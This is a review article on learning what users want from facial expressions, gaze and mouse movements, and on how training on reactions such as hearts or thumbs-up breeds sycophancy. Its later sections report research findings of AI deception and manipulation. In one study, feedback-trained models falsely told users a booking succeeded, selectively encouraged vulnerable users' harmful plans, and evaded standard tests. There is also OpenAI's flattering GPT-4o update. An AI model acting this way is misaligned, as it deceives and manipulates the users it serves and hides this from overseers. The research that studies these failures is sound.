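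Trainers who thought their expressions mattered exaggerated them, especially around the mouth. This made their feedback easier to predict, but it also changed what the network was predicting, because trainers who are told that a smile means approval can smile deliberately to give feedback, just as they would press a key. Few users have such an arrangement with an assistant, so the group with neither the instruction nor the leaderboard is a better guide to what users' faces would reveal. Even that group was paying close attention to Mario, and the network only had to interpret moments when a trainer was giving feedback, so it never had to work out whether a smile was a reaction to the game or to a joke from across the room.

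To find out whether Mario could learn from faces alone, the researchers replaced the recorded keypresses with the network's predictions and repeated the training on the recordings. In three of the four groups, this worked only slightly better than random feedback. In the group with 79% accuracy, Mario's score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 with every approval and disapproval received correctly. Neither version played well, since finishing a level earned 100 points.

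Mario's score rose quickly at first and then fell, even with perfect feedback. According to Li and colleagues, trainers first taught Mario to run to the right, which finishes the level, and then moved on to more complicated behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms. Mushrooms earned no points, and Mario had to unlearn running to the right to get them. So the trainers may have been getting more of what they wanted while the score fell. The system learned which actions people approved of in which situations, but it had no way to represent a change in a trainer's goal.

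### Faces and a known reward

Cui and colleagues paid 17 observers in proportion to the earnings of a simulated taxi, so that the researchers would know what the observers wanted. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers knew that the researchers were filming their reactions, but not that a system might learn from them, so they had little reason to fake or exaggerate their responses.

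Because the researchers knew the true reward at every moment, they could train a network to predict it from observers' faces and head movements. The network's input didn't include the game. For each event, it used the observer's reaction to estimate how likely it was that the taxi had just gained 6 points, lost 1 or lost 5.

The system then had to work out which kind of object was worth which number of points. Three objects can have three values in six different ways, and the system started by treating all six as equally likely. Let $m$ be one of these six rankings, $q$ the event and $x$ the observer's reaction. Then

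$$P(m \mid q,x) \propto P(q \mid x,m) \, P(m).$$

Suppose the objects are a square, a triangle and a circle. The taxi drives over the square, and from the reaction the network estimates a 60% chance that it was worth 6 points, 25% for −1 and 15% for −5. The taxi then drives over the triangle, and the estimates for the same three values are 10%, 30% and 60%. The ranking in which the square is the passenger (6 points) and the triangle is the parked car (−5) scores $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The scores of all six possible rankings add up to 0.775, so the probability of this one rises from 17% to $0.36 / 0.775 \approx 46\%$ after two reactions.

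The network's rankings were significantly better than random ones (p = 0.0024) on held-out recordings from the same 17 people. Ten new observers then watched a taxi that changed its driving as it learned from their faces. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one that drove at random. In seven, the system ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best possible driving.

The task was hard for people too. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the objects disguised and tried to rank the objects from the observers' faces. They averaged 0.21 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing. The best scored 0.57, so the faces evidently conveyed useful information, but one researcher did worse than chance.

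Cui and colleagues also tested whether the network would work on a different task. Fourteen of the observers watched a robot arm that was supposed to put only aluminium cans in a recycling bin. The researchers adapted the network to score how positive each reaction was, then averaged the scores across observers to rank eight recordings of the robot. The correlation with the correct ranking was 0.70. This is encouraging because the network had learned only from reactions to the taxi. However, the ranking relied on combining many people's reactions to the same recording, and an assistant normally has only one user.

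The researchers could train the network and check its answers only because they already knew the reward. The experiment also avoided most of the difficulties an assistant would face in interpreting a frown at a letter, because the observers all wanted the taxi to earn money, they had nothing to do but watch it, and only three kinds of event could please or annoy them. Cui and colleagues point out that people usually have tasks of their own, so a system outside the laboratory would first have to work out whether a reaction was about its behaviour.

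### Changing an answer midway

A more recent system, *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026), uses a reader's facial expressions to adjust an explanation while they are still reading it. It combines a webcam with a small version of Meta's language model Llama 3. Software estimates the likelihood of each of seven expressions: neutral, happy, sad, surprised, afraid, disgusted or angry. Aura converts these into estimates of engagement, confusion, frustration and boredom, which matter more to a teacher. The conversion is based on more than 9,000 video clips of people learning online, labeled for these four states.

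Aura combines each new estimate with its earlier ones, so a blink or a passing grimace doesn't change the answer. It can then continue as before, or switch to an analogy, a concrete example, simpler language, a summary or a more supportive tone. It switches at the end of a sentence and waits at least three seconds before switching again.

Schuchert and Holz decided in advance that engagement was good. Aura's reward is positive when the user is engaged and negative when they are confused, frustrated or bored, with a small penalty for each change of style. Its policy for choosing between styles came from 24,929 conversations generated by GPT-4o. A real user's face therefore affects Aura's estimate of their state, but not Aura's goal.

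Engagement is a sensible aim for a tutor, but users don't always want it. Aura would count boredom and confusion as failures. Yet a bored user may already understand the explanation and want it to end, and a confused user may be working through a difficult idea that a simpler explanation could leave out.

In the evaluation, 20 people, mostly students, used Aura, the plain Llama 3 model and GPT-4o to learn distinctions, such as the one between two types of statistical error. They rated their understanding before and after each conversation, then classified four new examples. The gain in the table is the improvement they reported divided by the largest improvement possible, so going from 3 to 5 on the seven-point scale is a gain of 0.5.

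| | Aura | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in self-rated understanding | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Correct classifications | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.4% |
| Time spent with the assistant | 73 seconds | 100 seconds | 93 seconds |
| Participants who ranked it first | 11 | 5 | 4 |

People finished sooner with Aura and did about as well on the questions. They rated their understanding significantly higher with Aura than with Llama 3 in a direct comparison (p = 0.028), but the evidence for this improvement is weak because a test of all three assistants together found no reliable difference (p = 0.167). Participants reported slightly less frustration and confusion with Aura, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

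The study doesn't show that Aura did better because it read users' faces. Participants praised Aura for being concise, and a version that gave everyone shorter answers might have saved just as much time. Schuchert and Holz could have tested whether reading faces mattered by feeding Aura a recording of somebody else's face. If users had liked that version equally well, the webcam would have been unnecessary. They argue that removing any part of Aura would turn it back into Llama 3, but this test would have kept every part.

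Even if the webcam did help, Aura inferred only that an explanation was going badly, not which part the user didn't understand. That may be enough for a tutor, because an example or simpler wording can help with many kinds of confusion. It would be less useful for the letter of condolence, where the two most likely fixes are opposites.

### Gaze and mouse movements

Emotional reactions are only one kind of behaviour that could replace deliberate ratings, which are rare. Chang and colleagues report that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They take this figure from *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes learning from users' expressions of dissatisfaction instead. The logs of the Google coding assistant also show that users rated very few answers.

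People comment on answers much more often than they rate them. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined 109 conversations turn by turn and found that in the later turns of long conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback. However, using this feedback to try to improve a language model had mixed results.

Chang and colleagues recorded, ten times a second, where 59 online workers looked and moved the mouse while asking language models 1,336 questions about topics of their choice. This source of data requires neither a rating nor an emotion. In 695 cases, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

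These preferences were nearly impossible to predict from the text alone. Models that Chang and colleagues trained for this were right about 55% of the time, regardless of their size, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 53% of the time without special training. Both answers usually came from good models and had no obvious errors, so the text often gave little reason to prefer one. With gaze and mouse movements, accuracy rose to 64%.

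Mouse data was more useful than gaze data, as accuracy fell to 61% without mouse data and to 63% without gaze data. People scroll as they read a long answer, so mouse data shows how far they have read, and they tend to finish answers they like. This link between reading further and liking the text could easily fail in other settings. For example, someone checking a contract may read a bad draft more carefully than a good one.

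The 64% can't be compared directly with the accuracy of up to 79% for the Mario trainers' faces, because Li and colleagues' network had to distinguish approval from disapproval, whereas Chang and colleagues' model had to choose between two answers that the user may have liked almost equally. A fair comparison would require recording faces, eyes and mouse movements in the same conversations.

Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Training on preferences predicted from text alone raised the average score by 0.12, while training on preferences predicted from both text and mouse movements raised it by 0.35. Training on the preferences that the workers had stated raised it by only 0.11.

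Predictions of people's preferences worked better than the preferences themselves, which seems odd. Chang and colleagues argue that this is because each prediction, unlike the workers' choices, came with a level of confidence, so training could concentrate on the clearest cases. Another possible explanation is that the language model that scored the answers rated them differently than the workers would have. Training with gaze and mouse data still improved the answers in a check with human judges, but the check covered only 30 questions and one of the eight models.

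The researchers still needed the workers' stated preferences to learn what a given pattern of scrolling meant. Once trained, the model could estimate which of two answers a person preferred, but not why. Similarly, an assistant editing a letter might learn that the user prefers the second draft, but not whether the reason is its length or the fishing trip.

### Language models and described emotions

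Language models can use much more context than a network that sees only a face. If someone writes that they were disappointed with an assistant's shortened version of a condolence letter, a model can consider what such letters are for and what the assistant cut. *What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella, 2023) tested this kind of reasoning by asking GPT-4 to work out a person's goal, belief or emotion from the other two.

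Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) tested this more systematically in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models*. One of their stories is about Amy, who has applied to a local state college and a private one. Readers learn which college accepted her, whether she thought she could influence the decision, and how she felt about the result. They then infer which college she wanted. Other questions leave out a different part of the story, such as the emotion or the result. The researchers compared the models' answers to the 1,280 questions with answers from 567 people.

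GPT-4 chose the same goal as most people in 88.6% of cases when it reasoned step by step, and in 71.1% when it didn't. Individual participants agreed with the majority of the others 86.1% of the time, so with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 gave the most common answer about as often as a typical person.

These questions about goals were easy, though. Amy wanted one of two colleges and exactly one had accepted her, so joy means she wanted that college and disappointment means she wanted the other. A reader only has to know whether her emotion is pleasant. Grace's desires in the story about the plane crash were easy to infer for the same reason. Amy is also fictional, so she can't correct a misreading that everyone shares. The scores show how well GPT-4 matched people's ideas about emotions, and those ideas can be wrong.

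The models had more trouble with some other appraisals. On whether a character saw the result as safe, Claude 3.5 agreed with the majority 60.9% of the time, compared with 70.3% for participants. Pictures of the character's face helped the models name emotions but made their answers about appraisals worse.

In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, Yeo and Jaidka (2025) gave models less help. They described situations like the one in *Golden Balls* and told the models only which of six emotions one of the two people felt. The models had to infer what had happened and how the person appraised it. All four models, OpenAI's o3-mini and three small open ones, correctly associated joy with getting what one wants. But they tended to explain anger, disappointment and regret in the same way, by inferring that the person had cooperated and been betrayed. They were also unreliable at inferring whom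 the person held responsible.

The question may have caused some of these mistakes. A player who has been betrayed could feel any of the three emotions, so giving the same explanation for all three isn't necessarily wrong. The models should still have distinguished the appraisals, since anger and regret usually differ in whom the person blames. The standard here was appraisal theory, not reports from people who had played the game.

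*CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) used real people's reports instead. It collected 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events. The writers also explained how they had interpreted the event and rated their appraisals and emotions. Six models then predicted these ratings from the accounts. For 500 of the accounts, five other people did the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 predicted appraisals slightly better than the human observers did. Their average errors were 0.357 and 0.365, compared with 0.389 for people, where 0 is a perfect prediction. The two models were also better than people at identifying negative emotions but mostly worse at identifying positive ones, and often missed hope and gratitude. All the models were least accurate on appraisals of responsibility, control and certainty.

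The test closest to inferring a goal involved the written explanations, which could include what the writer had wanted or believed. The models read only the account of the event, then wrote their own explanations. In a sample of 100 accounts, human judges found the explanations by Claude and GPT-5.2 consistent with the writer's own in 57% of cases, compared with 45% for those by human observers. But the judges chose Claude's explanation as the best only about as often as a typical observer's, and GPT-5.2's less often.

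The models worked from the event and not from the emotion, so they were not using reverse appraisal to produce these explanations. But the result suggests that a language model may be able to guess a good deal about what someone wants before they react. If the assistant already thinks it likely that a passage about a fishing trip matters in a letter to an old friend, it has less need to learn this from the user's frown.

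Sun and colleagues also tested whether the explanations helped with the rest of the task. All six models predicted appraisals better when given the writer's own explanation. When given their own explanations instead, five of the six did worse, one only barely, and all six became worse at identifying negative emotions. One problem was that the models' explanations tended to exaggerate the emotions. An assistant that relies on its own explanation for a user's frown could make its errors worse in the same way, and the user could correct them with a single sentence.

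The models were also poor at predicting how people would differ. Sun and colleagues asked four of them to reproduce the range of appraisals that different observers had given of the same account. Giving the models profiles of the observers' backgrounds and personalities didn't reliably help. This is a serious weakness for inferring values, since a system that describes the average person well may still be wrong about a particular user.

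Models that process speech as well as text have similar gaps. In *From Surface to Depth* (2026), four open models from 2024 scored between 11 and 43 for goal congruence, but between 5 and 22 for responsibility. Newer models may do much better, but in all of these tests that measured both, models were better at judging whether an event suited someone's goals than at judging who was to blame. An assistant with this weakness could tell that a user was unhappy with a letter but miss that they blamed themselves for giving unclear instructions.

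### Goals, satisfaction and values

The systems differ in how much they had to infer, because their designers supplied different parts of the answer.

| Study | Evidence | What the system estimated | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Faces of people training Mario | Approval or disapproval | The moments when people gave feedback, and the keys they pressed |
| Cui and colleagues | Faces and head movements | Which object was worth most | The true rewards, and a payment that made people want them |
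| Schuchert and Holz | Faces of people reading | Engagement, confusion, frustration or boredom | The rule that engagement is good |
| Chang and colleagues | Gaze and mouse movements | The preferred answer | People's stated preferences |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Emotions of fictional characters | Which of two results a character wanted | The result and both possible goals |

Cui and colleagues' taxi came closest to inferring a goal from real people's reactions. It was not told which objects its observers wanted it to pick up, but it usually inferred this from their faces. However, it had only six possible rankings to choose from, and the observers' deeper goal of earning money came from the researchers. GPT-4 also inferred goals, but only those of invented characters, and it had two options to choose from. Both systems succeeded where the goal was identifiable, because there were few alternatives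 and the events affected each one differently.

The Mario study, Aura and the experiment with mouse movements estimated how satisfied people were. Such estimates can be valuable when the goal is already clear. For example, a student using an AI tutor wants to understand the lesson, and a developer comparing two versions of an assistant may only need to know which one people prefer. But none of these systems could have discovered that a user wanted something its designers hadn't thought of.

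No system in these studies inferred a value, and none was designed to. To test one that was, researchers would need people whose values they had measured in some other way, preferably from later choices as well as a questionnaire. Some of these people would also have to want the same thing for different reasons. For example, two users might both want the fishing trip restored, one out of loyalty to a friend and the other out of pride in the writing. The system would observe their reactions and predict what each would give up to keep the trip. If its predictions were no better than those of a system given only the users' goals, it would have learned nothing about their values.

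Developers can train a model to get more of the reactions they like without inferring a user's goals or values. Meta has done this with users' heart reactions, and Tencent has done it with a simulated user's emotion scores.

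## What changes when the reaction becomes the training target

A user's smile may be good evidence that a letter is right as long as the developer only observes smiles. Training an assistant to get more smiles changes the letters users see, and users may smile at the new letters for other reasons.

### Four ways to get a smile

The assistant can get a smile by helping the user achieve their goal, such as by putting the fishing trip back in the letter. It can change what the user believes, by saying it kept every personal memory when it cut one. It can improve the user's mood, by telling them how lucky their friend is to have them. Or it can change only what the user displays, by ending with a warm thank-you that people smile at out of politeness. All four raise the score, so training makes all four more likely, and adding a compliment is easier than writing a better letter.

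Suppose 60% of the letters are good, and users smile at 50% of the good letters and 10% of the bad ones. Then 88% of the letters that get a smile are good. After training, the assistant adds a compliment to every letter, and users smile at 60% of the good letters and 50% of the bad ones. Users now smile at 56% of all letters, up from 34%, but the letters are no better. Only 64% of the letters that get a smile are good, compared with 60% of all letters, so a smile is now almost no evidence that a letter is good.

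*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a condition for when this happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It proves that training increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are more common among the model's high-scoring answers than among its answers in general. The same reasoning applies to other features of an answer. Let $A$ mean that an answer contains a compliment and $H$ that it gets a high score. Training on the high-scoring answers makes compliments more common if

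$$P(A \mid H) > P(A).$$

If 10% of all answers contain a compliment but 20% of the high-scoring ones do, a model that learns to imitate its high-scoring answers will move from 10% towards 20%, and another round of training can take it further. This can happen as long as compliments are more common in the answers that get smiles, even if they don't improve the letter or cause the smiles.

### Points for anger on Facebook

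Facebook used emotional reactions to rank posts before anyone trained chatbots on such reactions, and the people who wrote the posts adapted. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, which draws on internal documents, a new scoring system in early 2018 gave a post 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the person responding was to the person who posted, multiplying by 0.3 for strangers. It had surveyed more than 69,000 people about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful.

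At first, "angry" earned as many points as "love", so a post that infuriated a thousand people could rank as high as one that a thousand people loved. The weights were also the same in every country, even where a reaction meant something different. In Myanmar, for instance, people took "haha" as an insult when the post wasn't meant to be funny.

Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook's new system would strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. In surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. But the system also rewarded comments and reshares, so emoji reactions were only part of the cause.

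Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many "angry" emoji reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook had lowered the emoji's value to 1.5 points by 2020 and later cut it to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

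Twitter's ranking relied on engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

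The tweets Twitter selected made people feel more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness. Users liked these tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but the political ones made them angrier (by 0.37) and they liked those less (by 0.18). So a system that took strong feelings as a sign of success would have favoured political tweets that users said they didn't want. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the study captured each timeline at only one moment.

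### Training a chatbot to get hearts

Meta has trained a chatbot directly on an emotional reaction, the heart that Meta AI users can add to a message by holding a finger on it. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts partly because new users who sent more of them were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. This link was slightly stronger than the one for thumbs-up ratings. However, people can keep using a chatbot without benefiting from it.

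Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Han and colleagues therefore assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict hearts from a message and the conversation before it. They treated messages without a heart as negative examples, although most users who are happy with an answer presumably carry on without leaving one.

The reward model predicted hearts very well on average. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. Meta had not trained any of these versions directly on hearts, so the result shows how predictable hearts were when developers only observed them.

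The reward model was much worse at judging other qualities. It was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing such examples from the training data hardly helped. Han and colleagues relied instead on two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which they had trained on paid annotators' judgements.

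They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, varying only the weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million messages | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
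| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to almost 19%. Both results may be less certain than these figures suggest, because the calculations treat every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, so they don't show how much worse the answers were for real users.

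Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In the original data, a goodbye usually meant the user had finished, but the trained model sometimes said goodbye too early. In one case, it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When another user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight on hearts repeatedly said "bye". Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

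The goodbyes are the most obvious sign that something went wrong, but they probably produced few of the extra hearts. If a message with "bye" remained twice as likely to get a heart, the additional goodbyes would account for only about 2 percentage points of the 28% increase. A more cheerful tone probably mattered more. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users there may have enjoyed the cheerfulness, but someone writing a letter of condolence might not.

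With training, the reward model's average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the other. It still predicted which version would get more hearts, though it slightly overestimated how many. But more hearts now went with lower helpfulness, although Han and colleagues say the two were generally positively correlated. A developer who checked only whether the reward model could still predict hearts would have missed the decline in helpfulness.

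### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that they and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings may not have been enough to cause the problem alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause it, including changes to how the model used memory and recent data.

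The update had done well in tests before its release. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the update. But the user trial measured thumbs ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had also trained the model to improve those ratings. A model that had learned to get approval by flattering people would probably do well in such a trial.

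In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Someone may be pleased with an answer today and regret following it a week later. In more serious cases, the user may never realise that the answer was wrong. *Position* (2026) describes reports of people who told a chatbot they were frightened or unsure about what they were experiencing. The chatbot kept affirming their interpretation instead of suggesting a more ordinary one. If such a user felt relieved, training on that relief would reward the chatbot for leaving a false belief uncorrected.

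### An emotion score from a simulated user

Tencent used simulated users, whose goals its researchers could write down in advance. In *RLVER* (2025), Wang, Ma and colleagues had one language model play a person with a personality, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each reply from the model in training, the simulated user considered whether the reply suited its intention and how the character would feel, then raised or lowered an emotion score between 0 and 100. If the score after the last turn $T$ is $e_T$, the reward is

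$$r = \frac{e_T}{100}.$$

There were eight hidden intentions. Some simulated users wanted sincere praise, some wanted a critical analysis of the problem, and some believed they had done nothing wrong and wanted the other person to agree. Of two users who have quarrelled with a sister, one might want to hear that it wasn't their fault, and the other might want help seeing what they did wrong. If both end up at 90, each conversation produces a reward of 0.9, which doesn't show what either user wanted.

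The model in training can still learn to pick up hints of a user's intention from the conversation, because replies that suit that intention usually score higher. Training raised a small model's score on an empathy benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100, close to the 82.4 of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The model's math results got only slightly worse.

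This is an impressive improvement, but the simulation removed much of the uncertainty involved in interpreting a real person's frown. The simulated user's instructions made its emotions depend on its goal, and the training procedure received the emotion as a number rather than reading it from a face. The benchmark also used the same kind of simulated user, with the same eight intentions. Wang and colleagues point out that these emotion scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. However, their tests of the trained model's empathy relied on simulated users and language-model judges, so they don't show whether real people would feel understood.

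Even when its instructions included a goal, the simulated user sometimes responded well to general encouragement that didn't address that goal. Wang and colleagues also built a stricter version that was harder to please this way and revealed less about itself. The best model scored 59.6 with the stricter version, compared with 79.2 on the original benchmark. Part of the drop must come from the harder conversations, but some of the original score may have come from warmth alone.

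Training with the stricter users produced a worse model. It scored only 44.7 on the stricter benchmark, possibly because it received too little positive feedback to learn from. So a reward that depends more closely on the user's goal can be worse to train on.

Rewarding a reply for achieving the user's goal can also be a mistake. Suppose the user who wants to hear that the quarrel wasn't their fault actually started it. A reply that agrees with them would then get a high score for a comforting falsehood.

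### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who were easy to exploit. They started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the study's situations.

In one situation, the user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking system returned an error that only the assistant could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The lie changed what users believed but didn't get them their trip. In another, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the assistant highly if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them.

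Most real users wouldn't reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a mixed group. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to exploit, the model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average results would probably have missed this, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

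These experiments involved no real users, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their other situations was unrealistic, so the results don't show how common such manipulation would be in practice. But they do show that a model can learn to manipulate users without anyone intending it to, even if most users aren't vulnerable. An assistant that could see users' faces might have more clues about who is easy to please.

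### Combined rewards and constraints

Meta's main safeguard was to reward helpfulness and safety alongside hearts. This partly worked. With a moderate weight on hearts, Han and colleagues didn't see the repeated goodbyes, and helpfulness fell only slightly. But the model still gave more unsafe answers than the version trained without hearts, and nobody knew the right weight in advance. OpenAI also combined several rewards, and still released a model that flattered people.

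With a weighted sum, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. Han and colleagues suggest that future work make helpfulness a constraint, so that hearts count only if an answer is already helpful enough. An assistant could then say goodbye when the user was leaving but gain nothing by ending a conversation early. The constraint would depend on a good measure of helpfulness, since an unhelpful answer wrongly scored as helpful could still be rewarded for hearts.

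Williams and colleagues tested two other safeguards. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they were 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the assistant stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, which was harder to detect. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

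Developers can also try to suppress sycophancy directly. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that this can make a model less willing to change its answer when it should. For example, an assistant that has learned to resist its users might refuse to correct a name it misspelled. The paper's suppression experiments are preliminary, but the difficulty is real because agreeing with a user is sometimes right.

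### Later judgements, and reactions as a reason to ask

Another approach is to wait before asking for a rating. A user who wrongly believed their trip was booked would give a very different rating after arriving at the airport. Someone who enjoyed a compliment on their letter might notice the next day that it left out the fishing trip. But waiting doesn't help with falsehoods that nobody discovers, and many other things can affect a later judgement. Han and colleagues found that long-term outcomes, such as whether people keep using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict than heart reactions.

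Developers can also ask people what they want and reward that. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly 20 tweets they had collected for each person and re-ranking them by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, it fell sharply, and people did not see more tweets from their own side. The best result therefore depended on the researchers' judgement that hostility was bad, as well as on what people said they wanted.

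A more thorough remedy is to leave reactions out of the reward and use them only to decide when to ask the user whether anything is missing, since the answer is more informative than a frown. Because the assistant gains nothing from preventing frowns, training doesn't teach it to hide its mistakes. The closest evidence from practice is Facebook's decision to give angry reactions no points, which improved what people saw without making them less active. Facebook didn't replace the points with questions, so this supports only leaving reactions out of the reward.

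The incentive to prevent frowns can easily return. If the assistant responds to frowns by asking questions, and a developer penalises it for interrupting people, it can reduce the penalty by preventing frowns. If the developer rewards it when users answer that nothing is missing, it may learn to ask leading questions. Williams and colleagues expect that any kind of feedback can be manipulated to some extent.

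A developer can at least check whether training has changed what a reaction indicates. Before and after training, they could show a random sample of users the original letter with all deleted text crossed out, and ask whether the assistant had cut anything they wanted to keep. These answers should never become part of the reward. In the invented example with the compliments, the developer would find that the share of good letters among those that got a smile had fallen from 88% to 64%, and would know that the extra smiles did not come from better letters.
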